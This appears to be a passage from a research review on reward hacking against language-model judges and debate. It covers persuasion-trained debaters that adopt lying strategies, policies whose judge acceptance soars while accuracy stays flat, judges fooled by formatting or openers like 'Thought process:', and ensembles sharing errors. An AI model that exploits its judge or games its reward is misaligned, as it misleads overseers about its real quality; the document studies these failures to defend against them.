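Unlike these experiments, the one in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained models to debate, again using hidden stories. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. The researchers first trained GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts to act as the judge, because without this training it agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time.

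At each turn the debater wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The reward was the judge's final confidence in the debater's side, regardless of which answer was correct. A variant of direct preference optimisation then trained the debater to favour the speech with the higher reward. The fully trained debater won 67 per cent of its matches against other versions of itself, compared with 31 per cent for the starting model, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

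After training, debaters quoted 96 per cent more words from the story, while consultants quoted 70 per cent fewer, although the second figure is noisy. Arnesen and colleagues then used GPT-4o as a new judge. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants seem to have partly learned what worked on one particular judge, which is an early form of judge exploitation.

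To find out what the opponent contributes, the team compared several steps between consultancy and debate:

| What the judge saw | Judge correct |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants on opposite sides, scored separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants side by side | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side could answer the other | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from hearing both sides. Judges did as well after one round, before either debater could reply, as after two. This fits poorly with the original argument, which relies on refutation to expose lies. In these debates, the opponent seems to have helped mainly by supplying the evidence for the other answer, and perhaps by reducing the reward for unsupported claims during training. The experiment covered only reading comprehension.

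### Evolving strategies for persuasion or for truth

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) directly compared persuasion and truth as optimization targets. They left the model unchanged and evolved the instructions that told it how to debate. They began with 35 short instructions in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception, which competed in debates about hidden stories. In each generation, they dropped the weaker half of each family, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. As a control, they reversed the selection for one family of deliberately inept strategies.

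The team ran this process for 20 generations under each of two scoring rules. The persuasion rule rewarded an instruction for winning debates, whichever answer the debater defended. The truth rule rewarded a pair of instructions jointly when the judge picked the right answer. The researchers then measured the *generalisation gap*, the judge's accuracy on the questions used during evolution minus its accuracy on new ones. A large positive gap suggests that the strategies fit the old questions too closely.

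They used three sizes of the model Qwen 2.5 and sets of 3, 5, 10 or 100 questions, for a total of 12 conditions. Persuasion had the smaller gap in 10 of them. The largest difference was about 14 points, for the smallest model with three questions. In the bachelor's thesis behind the study, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, Reedi counts the advantage as statistically significant in 8 of the 12.

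This evidence is weak. Nine of the conditions used ten or fewer questions to evolve the strategies and ten or fewer to test them. The confidence intervals came from resampling the strategies, not the questions, so they don't reflect how much the result might change with different questions. With 100 questions, persuasion led by 0.6 points for the smallest model and 3.2 for the largest, while truth led by 1.6 for the middle one. The count also treats a more negative gap as better, although a negative gap may only mean that the new questions were easier.

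A small gap does not imply high accuracy, since strategies that had learned nothing would also have a gap close to zero. The persuasion rule never used the gold labels, so its strategies had little chance to overfit to them, and one would expect a gap about this small even if persuasion did nothing to favour the truth. More importantly, persuasion often matched or beat the truth rule's accuracy on new questions. In one condition, the strategies' ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the judge's accuracy on new questions, but the inept strategies were included and may account for much of that correlation.

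In one run of the same study, with 100 questions, the rationality strategies led for most of the evolution, but the deception family overtook them in the last two generations. That family's starting instructions included "You lie" and "You invent data", and the judge's prompt gave it no way to tell real quotations from invented ones. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone, because it can encourage deception.

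### What happens without checkable evidence

Irving and colleagues had pointed out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody can reveal the coin. Khan and colleagues tested something similar by removing parts of their debates. Without quotations, the judge became less accurate, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie about the story more easily. With quotations alone, the judge was more accurate than with both quotations and arguments, so the arguments favoured the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because they make the debates more natural for people to read.

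This makes the results hard to extend to ordinary arguments. A verified quotation can show that a report contains a certain figure, but not that the figure supports the conclusion. Every figure in the speed-camera argument could be accurate, since its flaw lies in how the city chose the junctions. To refute the argument, an opponent would have to explain that flaw, and the judge would have to follow the explanation. Arnesen and colleagues found little effect for refutation.

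### When rhetoric sways the judge

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether people can be swayed even when they hear both sides. Each of 369 participants read a debate about a detective story and chose between two suspects. The researchers told both debaters to stick to the facts of the story. In most debates, they then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for instance by adding jargon, padding or logical fallacies. They rewrote the side accusing the real culprit as often as the side accusing the innocent suspect.

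The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. No technique had a significant effect by itself. The team had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six LLM judges, so typical manipulative writing might have a smaller effect.

The opponent in these debates was also weaker than a real one, because Liu and colleagues left its speeches unchanged. Its rebuttal answered the original argument and could not mention the trick, which a live opponent might have exposed. Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others, but only 30 per cent of participants did so.

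Participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. However, they used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each, so two of the stories may have been harder. The reasons participants gave for their verdicts are more informative. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges towards such evidence, but they have not tested whether this would make judges more accurate.

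## The view that a fixed judge ends up rewarding plausible errors

A reference-free judge has to score an answer by how right it looks. Right answers usually look right, so such a judge is often useful on ordinary text. But some wrong answers also look right and earn the policy the same reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that convincing an LLM judge is often easier than solving the task. If so, training against a fixed judge, one that stays the same throughout, will tend to find convincing wrong answers and make them common.

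*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example from mathematics. A small policy got the last sum in its solution wrong, adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model nearly five times the policy's size, accepted the solution.

### How quality rises and then falls

Testing this view requires knowing the real quality of the policy's answers throughout training, and asking people each time would cost too much. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, as the truth. They used this gold judge to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller judges and scored the same answers with the gold judge, without using the gold scores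 to train the policy.

As the smaller judge's score climbed, the gold score rose for a while and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas describe the gold score well:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, with the starting model's average set to zero. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the judge and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall.

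The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, beyond which the trained policy is worse than the model it started from.

For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so the number of draws, N, determines the distance, d. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 draws, and returns to its starting level at d = 4, which would take about 24 million. A developer who draws too many samples therefore wastes effort long before quality falls below where it started. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger divergences. Without a penalty, its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. But it also needs more divergence than best-of-N to achieve the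 same improvement.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, although a larger model might be expected to exploit the judge sooner. The team tried only these two sizes. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model stopped the policy earlier, as ending the training would, without raising the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

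Independent normal errors can't make quality fall, as the worked example with 100 arguments showed. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the policy's answers move outside the range of text the judge learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, the judge will learn to reward length, and will keep rewarding it after answers are so long that more length no longer helps.

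One riddle from their experiments, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows what the judge selected as the number of draws increased:

| Draws | Selected answer | Small judge's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

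The small judge scored the tornado above the right answer. The last row also shows a weakness in the experiment, because the gold judge, which is itself a model, scored the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out a second source of error, the difference between what raters approve of and what they really want.

In mathematics, a known answer can replace the gold judge, which avoids this problem. In one small experiment, a classifier learned to tell solutions with correct final answers from those with incorrect ones. It then picked the solution it rated highest from N solutions by a weak model. As N grew, the share of correct picks often rose and then fell.

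The pattern also appears with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fit the results of preference training well, measuring quality by GPT-4's preferences. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the same rise and fall with LLM judges that did not reason before scoring.

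More data improves a judge, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. Their theory gives an intuitive reason. M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and the data don't help to choose among the rest. A policy can therefore gain at most about as much as it would from picking the best of 2M random draws, and that gain grows only with √(log M). Five hundred times as much data would raise the maximum gain by roughly 40 per cent and double the divergence that is useful to the policy. The peak gold scores followed this rule closely, although a rule based on log M fitted almost as well. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they did not test a policy that changes during training.

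### The gap between acceptance and accuracy

On questions with one right answer, simple arithmetic relates a judge's acceptance rate to the truth. Let EM, for *exact match*, be the share of the policy's answers that are right. Let FPR be the judge's false-positive rate and FNR its *false-negative rate*, the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts some right answers and some wrong ones, so its overall acceptance rate is

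p = EM·(1 − FNR) + (1 − EM)·FPR

Subtracting EM from both sides gives the gap between how good the policy seems and how good it is:

p − EM = (1 − EM)·FPR − EM·FNR

The false-positive rate can't exceed 1 and the false-negative rate can't go below 0, so the gap is at most 1 − EM, the share of answers that are wrong.

This holds for every judge, good or bad, so it isn't evidence that training makes judges fail. But it does show that a judge's failure can be larger when the policy is less accurate. A judge that accepts everything overstates the policy's accuracy by the most possible, which is 7 points if the policy is right 93 per cent of the time and 80 points if it is right 20 per cent of the time.

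### Self-play on school mathematics

A self-play experiment from July 2026 came close to that limit. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, served as both the policy that wrote answers and the judge that accepted or rejected them without seeing a reference answer. In each of two rounds, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Direct preference optimisation then trained the policy to favour accepted answers over rejected ones.

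A program measured accuracy by comparing the policy's final answers with the known answers to 1,319 questions kept out of training. The results did not affect the reward.

Acceptance rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The gap between them grew from 0.52 to 0.74, out of a possible 0.80. By the end, the judge accepted right answers only about 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.93 and a false-negative rate of about 0.01. With those rates, the formula gives a gap of 0.80 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.01 ≈ 0.74.

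The starting figures help explain why this happened. Even if the judge accepted every right answer, only 28 per cent (0.20/0.72) of the answers it accepted would have been right. If the training questions were similar, most of the answers the policy learned to favour were wrong.

Larger models did not escape the problem. The next table gives results on a smaller set of 128 test questions, where each model again judged its own answers:

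| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Acceptance after | Gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.794 | 0.635 | 0.841 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.305 | 0.299 | 0.909 | 0.609 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.320 | 0.331 | 0.951 | 0.620 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.922 | 0.531 | 0.609 |

A control run used the same training method but chose the better of two answers by checking them against the known correct answers instead of using the judge. It did not produce the same inflation, so the judge's reward, not the training method, caused it. Accuracy did not improve in the control run either, so the flat accuracy in the main experiment can't show that the judge held the policy back.

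*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* reports a case where relying on a judge does seem to have prevented a gain in accuracy. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained about 5 points of accuracy in 150 steps when rewards were based on known answers, but its accuracy stayed flat when the judge provided the rewards. A policy a third of that size made no clear gain with either kind of reward.

The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter during self-play, so the Qwen policy had not simply learned to exploit the preference for long answers that judges often show. Judges from other model families also accepted many of these wrong answers, and more than half of the wrong answers still passed when three judges from different families all had to agree. Making the judge commit to its own answer first removed almost all the false positives.

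The result is less consistent with another policy, Gemma-3-12B. In three of five runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no change in accuracy, but the other two runs showed no inflation. In the three inflated runs, the answers also became longer, and at least 40 per cent hit the length limit, up from 14 per cent, so length may have contributed to the inflation.

The experiment's main limitation is that the policy had to return a final answer and a brief trace without reasoning first, which is why it got only a fifth of these easy questions right. The same model solves 93 per cent of them when it can reason first. The gap was far smaller when the policy reasoned step by step. The bound partly explains this, since an accurate policy makes few errors. The judge's reasoning was also limited, because it was told to solve each problem independently but had only 256 tokens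 for its whole reply.

The problem also appeared outside school mathematics, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. A programming test answers some of the doubts about suppressed reasoning, because the policy could reason at length. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems and then chose among them as judge. The judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points above the share of programs that passed hidden tests when there was one program per problem, and 59 points above it when the judge chose from 16. Some increase in acceptance was inevitable, since 16 attempts offer more chances to find one the judge accepts, but the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27 to 29 per cent. These problems were hard for the policy, and the danger seems greatest where a policy is often wrong, which is also where developers most want training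 to help.

### Which errors a policy can learn

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of imperfect judges and other automatic checkers. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find an error and repeat it. A judge's false-positive rate before training therefore does not determine what happens during training.

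If a checker's errors are random, its average reward still separates right answers from wrong ones, but by a smaller margin. The margin shrinks by a factor of

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

A checker with a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1 has J = 0.7. A policy trained against it learns more slowly but still moves towards correct answers. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero it favours wrong answers. In the self-play experiment, J had fallen to about 0.06 by the end of training. The policy had moved towards the kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepts, so the judge's errors were not random.

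Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with errors planted in an arithmetic checker. With an error-free checker, the policy reached 85.6 per cent accuracy. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent. When it accepted any answer opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent. When such a trigger worked only half the time, it did no such damage, because writing it earned too little reward compared with answering correctly.

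Some flawed checkers also remained usable throughout training. In another study they cite, faulty tests passed wrong programs and inflated the training reward, but accuracy on new problems did not suffer and the flaw did not spread over 800 steps. The claim that a fixed judge "ends up" rewarding plausible errors is therefore too strong if it means that every fixed judge must fail, because the policy has to exploit a flaw often enough for training to reinforce the behavior. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a strong judge's score stayed close to that of a panel of reference judges throughout training.

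The word "plausible" can also be too narrow, because some of the errors a fixed judge rewards would convince no reader. One judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey tended to accept stock openings, and training against it led the policy to write nothing but "Thought Process:" in 94 per cent of its answers. With another judge, half the training runs on one maths benchmark collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

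Code is a less extreme case. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) trained a policy on an LLM judge's verdicts and then ran a basic syntax check on the policy's code. The share of answers that were not valid Python rose from 0.42 to 66.90 per cent. The judge still accepted 61 per cent of the invalid programs, compared with 83 per cent of the valid ones. The judge's headline score changed by less than one point, partly because it counts a question as solved if the judge approves any of 128 attempts.

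### When the judge could see the answer

In the maths experiments, the judge had to find a mistake in the working or work out the answer itself. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a failure in which the judge only had to compare two short answers. Su trained models on HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. In one run with Qwen3-4B, the share of answers judged correct on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training, jumped from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent after about 400 steps.

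The judge had a reference answer to check against. Su used the grading instructions for SimpleQA, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) explains that this grader sees both the model's answer and the reference answer. It should mark the model's answer as correct only if that answer fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it.

The policy had not learned more facts. Su checked a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, and the judge accepted 47 of the answers (31.3 per cent). This is much lower than the 95 per cent on the training curve, and Su does not explain the difference. Only 6.7 per cent of the 150 answers contained the reference answer or its main words, and about 40 of the 47 accepted answers contained neither. Five repeat gradings gave almost the same total, so the judge was not marking at random.

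The presentation had changed. The policy now wrote longer answers with headings, bold text and bullet points, and many included an invented section called "Key context". To test whether the layout mattered, Su had GPT-4o reformat answers from several models without changing their content, and then had the judge mark them again. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3 to 17.3 per cent, and to 20.0 per cent when GPT-5 did the reformatting.

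Su concludes that the judge favours structured formatting and that the trained policy had already taken full advantage of this. The figures only partly support the second claim. Reformatting by GPT-5 slightly lowered the trained policy's score, but reformatting by GPT-4o raised it on SimpleQA from 31.3 to 41.3 per cent, about as much as it raised the other models' scores. A reformatting model that knew the correct answer might also have added it, and Su does not report how many reformatted answers contained it. The comparison with the reference answers does not have this weakness and leaves little doubt that the judge accepted many wrong answers.

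Other judges have failed even when given the correct answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained a small model to check maths answers against a reference. The checker did well on a fixed set of answers before being used to supply rewards. After about 450 training iterations, its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's assessments of the same answers. The policy's accuracy then dropped, and training eventually collapsed.

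The failure Su reported occurred in only one of 16 runs, and none of the other models or mixtures of training data produced it. Su then replaced the long grading instructions with a five-line prompt that asks whether the two answers mean the same thing, and removed the randomness from the judge's replies. Su says the problem has not returned in "many more" runs, but doesn't give the number. If the changes had no effect and each run still had a one-in-16 chance of failing, it would take 47 runs for the probability of seeing no failures to fall below 5 per cent.

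## The view that several judges together are safer than one

Suppose that three judges each accept one wrong answer in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three accept only 0.8 per cent of wrong answers (0.2³), so a policy gains little by fooling one of them. If they all make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 20 per cent even when all three must agree. The value of an ensemble depends on how much real judges' mistakes overlap, and on whether training increases that overlap.

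### Rules for combining scores

The simplest rule for combining the judges' scores is to take the mean. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares it with two more cautious rules. The first takes the lowest score, so an answer does well only if every judge rates it highly. The second takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the spread, which penalises answers that the judges disagree about. That paper measures the spread by the variance, while *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard deviation.

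Here are three invented arguments, with scores out of 10 from three judges:

| Argument | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5, 6, 7 | 6.0 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Flawed, fools one judge | 10, 5, 4 | 6.3 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Flawed, fools all three | 7, 8, 9 | 8.0 | 7 | 7.2 |

The first judge alone would score the second argument 5 points above the sound one. Averaging the judges' scores cuts that lead to 0.3 points, and both cautious rules score the sound argument higher. But the third argument scores 2 points above the sound one under every rule, and the judges' scores for it differ exactly as much as their scores for the sound one do.

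Taking the minimum also requires the judges to use a common scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so one model might score every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others, and its score would then always be the minimum. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues trained their models to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

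### What shared errors cost

In the earlier example of choosing among 100 arguments, quality had variance 1 and the judge's error had variance 4. Suppose J such judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ. The error in their mean score then has variance

4 · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

This is a standard formula, which Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use to analyse selection by a panel. It gives these results for the argument with the highest mean score:

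| Judges | Correlation of errors | Variance of the mean's error | Quality of the top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4.00 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.67 | 1.31 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.00 | 1.12 |

A panel of judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 never does better than two independent judges, however large the panel is, so three independent judges will always do better than it does.

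Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a similar result for training with a drift penalty. They assume that a developer draws judges independently from one source, such as repeated training runs, and averages their scores. As the number of judges n grows, the ideal policy's true quality approaches its value under the source's average judge, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. That average judge is perfect if the judges' errors cancel out on average, but if the judges share a bias, adding more of them only makes the averaged scores reflect that bias more closely.

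### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large reward model stands in for the truth and smaller ones learn to imitate it. Each ensemble had five small reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs, the team flipped a quarter of the training labels to simulate disagreement among human raters.

In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 draws, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single judge by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. Quality never fell under the two cautious rules, but with noisy labels it did fall when the judges' scores were averaged. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the fall in quality but didn't eliminate it. Adding a weak drift penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it. A single judge needed a penalty 20 times as strong,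 which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using reward models trained on human annotations. To test where an ensemble's diversity should come from, they pretrained five models on general text, each with a different random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on the annotations. The resulting 25 judges had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But when judges from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

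Ensembles of judges that differed in pretraining did better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. In one best-of-N test on summaries, the average single judge's choices beat the starting model's summaries 85.3 per cent of the time. Varying only the fine-tuning raised this to 87.3 per cent, and varying the pretraining raised it to 90 per cent. These figures may be too high, because the model that decided the winners was trained on the same preference data as the judges. A separate LLM judge, not trained on that data, also favoured the ensembles, but it found more cases in which reinforcement learning made the answers worse.

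In the pretraining ensembles, every judge still rewarded some of the same flaws. About 8 per cent of the answers in the dialogue data contained lists, compared with about half of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for general quality. When it was trained for factual consistency, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the judges extrapolate in the same way when answers are far from the training data.

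The difference in data may help explain why the two teams disagree. Coste and colleagues trained their judges only to imitate another model, so the judges' errors were failures of imitation. Human preference data can also lead every judge to learn the same misleading association, such as a slight preference for longer summaries. The cautious rules also mattered less in the second study, where averaging the judges' scores usually worked best or nearly so.

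### Disagreement as a warning sign

Penalising the spread of the judges' scores makes sense only if disagreement is a sign of poor quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with two reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary answers from the starting model, disagreement had a correlation of −0.05 with the gold score, so it was almost unrelated to quality. On extreme answers, the correlation was −0.70. They conclude that penalising disagreement throughout training may mostly add noise.

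The −0.70 partly reflects how the extreme answers were produced. They came from a policy trained to write text that one judge scored highly and the other scored poorly, as material for training a more resistant judge. A low score from the second judge is itself evidence of poor quality, and ordinary training does not reward a policy for keeping that score low.

Disagreement among judges also can't reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by substitution. If three judges all give an argument 8, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3 and every judge has overrated it by 5. The scores are the same either way, so no calculation based on them alone can distinguish the two cases.

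A panel whose judges disagree less can even be less reliable. In the example where each judge has an error variance of 4, three judges with independent errors have an average spread, measured as variance, of 2.67, and their mean score has an error variance of 1.33. If the correlation between their errors rises to 0.9, the spread falls to 0.27, but the error variance of the mean rises to 3.73.

### A unanimous panel under self-play

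Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran the earlier self-play experiment on school mathematics, in which the judge's acceptance rate rose but accuracy did not. The policy had trained against its own verdicts, so judges from other model families might have caught its mistakes. Zhou had three judges mark the answers again and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The table gives the share of wrong answers accepted in one run:

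| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three must accept | 44% | 55% |
| All three, if their errors were independent | 24% | 47% |

This was the run most favourable to the panel. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers after self-play.

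Shared errors explain only part of the failure. Even if their errors had been independent, a panel of judges this lenient would have passed 47 per cent of the wrong answers. The larger problem was that each judge accepted most of the wrong answers on its own. The panel did barely better than its strictest member. On 117 questions, the panel went from unanimous rejection to unanimous acceptance, although two of its three judges were not used in the training.

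Using the panel's verdict as the reward made things worse. In a smaller test, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent, with no change in accuracy. The share accepted by a larger judge, which Zhou had kept out of the training, also rose, from 56 to 85 per cent.

Averaging judges' verdicts has failed in a similar way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy was trained on the average verdict of four models, including itself. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose at first, then fell while the average verdict kept improving. The policy had learned patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted even when the solution was wrong. In a run with a single judge, showing that judge the correct answer for 1 per cent of the training prompts largely prevented this, so a small share of correct answers helped more than three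 extra judges did.

### The proof about combining rules

Zhou also proves that a broad class of rules for combining judges' verdicts has the blind spot that the judges share. The proof assumes that every judge responds to the same signal, how plausible a wrong answer looks, and that greater plausibility never makes a judge less likely to accept the answer. It also assumes that the judges decide independently once plausibility is fixed, which is the most favourable case for an ensemble.

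The combining rule can be unanimity, a majority vote or something more elaborate. It must accept any answer that all the judges accept, and one more judge accepting an answer must never change the panel's verdict from "accept" to "reject".

The proof assigns each judge a random number between 0 and 1, and the judge accepts if the number is no higher than its chance of accepting. Making the answer more plausible can only raise these chances, so with the same random numbers, every judge that accepted before still accepts, and others may join them. Since the rule never penalises acceptance, the panel can't switch to rejecting the answer. The panel also accepts at least as often as all its judges accept together. If three judges each independently accept a very plausible wrong answer 95 per cent of the time, the panel accepts it at least about 86 per cent of the time (0.95³).

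Subtracting the spread can violate the first condition, because one judge's acceptance may increase disagreement enough to lower the combined score. But the 86 per cent minimum depends only on the second condition, which still holds because there is no disagreement to penalise when all the judges accept an answer.

The proof relies on the strong assumption that the judges share a single signal. It would not cover a panel in which one judge checked the arithmetic and another checked whether the solution answered the question, because a change that satisfied the first might make the second more likely to reject. In Zhou's data, the judges' acceptances of wrong answers had pairwise correlations of 0.29 to 0.38. These correlations show that the judges had something in common, but they are too modest to show that plausibility alone drove the verdicts. The proof also does not establish that a policy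 will find answers that every judge accepts, and only the experiments support that claim.

### Where panels have helped

Recent panels have done better where nobody had trained a policy against them. In Zhou's programming test, which used programs from an untrained policy, the strictest of three judges accepted 26 per cent of wrong programs. Requiring all three to accept a program lowered that to 16 per cent, which was still 2.4 times the rate expected if the judges' errors were independent.

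Afrin and Shihab tested every possible panel drawn from five judges. Each panel chose among up to 32 answers to school maths questions, all written by a small model that was not trained further. With 32 answers to choose from, the panel of five picked correct answers about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overstated the quality of its choices less than they did. The gain was small partly because the model was weak, with only 3 per cent of its answers correct. Using the lowest judge's score, or penalising answers on which the judges' scores were spread out, did not clearly beat averaging the scores.

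Most panels contain far fewer independent opinions than judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to label how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. For J judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the number of effective votes is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), here 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. A majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent in a simulation with independent errors. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included pairs on which those people disagreed.

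The best single judge matched Kohli's panel on one dataset and beat it by 2.5 and 6.5 points on two others. But a developer needs gold labels to find out which judge is best. Without them, a panel at least reduces the risk of relying on a poor judge.

In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for e-commerce data, a panel of 21 judges beat all of its members despite having only about 2.6 effective votes. That is close to Kohli's figure, so effective votes alone don't explain why one panel beat its best member and the other did not. Kohli points out that a majority vote can dilute the verdicts of a judge that is much better than the rest, so it may also matter how evenly matched the judges are. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. A developer adding a judge is therefore usually better off choosing a model from a new family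 than another version of one already on the panel.

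## The view that a judge can be trained or prompted to resist

Adding judges to a panel does little to catch wrong answers that all of them accept. A developer can instead try to make one judge harder to fool, either by retraining it on answers that fooled it or by changing the steps it follows before giving a verdict.

Retraining of this kind is called *adversarial training*, and it works as a loop:

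1. Train a model to write answers that the judge overrates.
2. Add those answers to the judge's training data, each marked as worse than an ordinary answer to the same prompt.
3. Retrain the judge on the enlarged data.
4. Attack the new judge in the same way, and stop when the attacks no longer work.

The second step is the hard one, because it requires establishing that the answers really are bad. Sometimes this is easy. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed when the policy began writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge accepted these even though it had been given the correct answer. To fix this, the team took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them all as wrong and added them to 160,000 graded examples. Judges trained on the combined data hardly ever accepted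 the ten empty answers used as a test, none of which had been in the added data. The smaller of the two judges still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers (kappa 0.90).

Nobody had to read those 20,000 examples to label them, because an opening sentence rarely solves a problem. A complete argument with a flaw in the middle is much harder to label.

### Finding bad answers with a second judge

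Bukharin and colleagues call their version of the loop Adv-RM. It uses a second judge in place of human labels. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model to maximise

R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the score from the judge under attack and R₂ is the score from the second judge. Both scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weight λ is usually above 1, and the team tried 8, 10 and 12. The attacker earns this reward only if R₁ is higher than the average score that the first judge gives to the starting model's answers to the same prompt. Otherwise it gets a much lower one.

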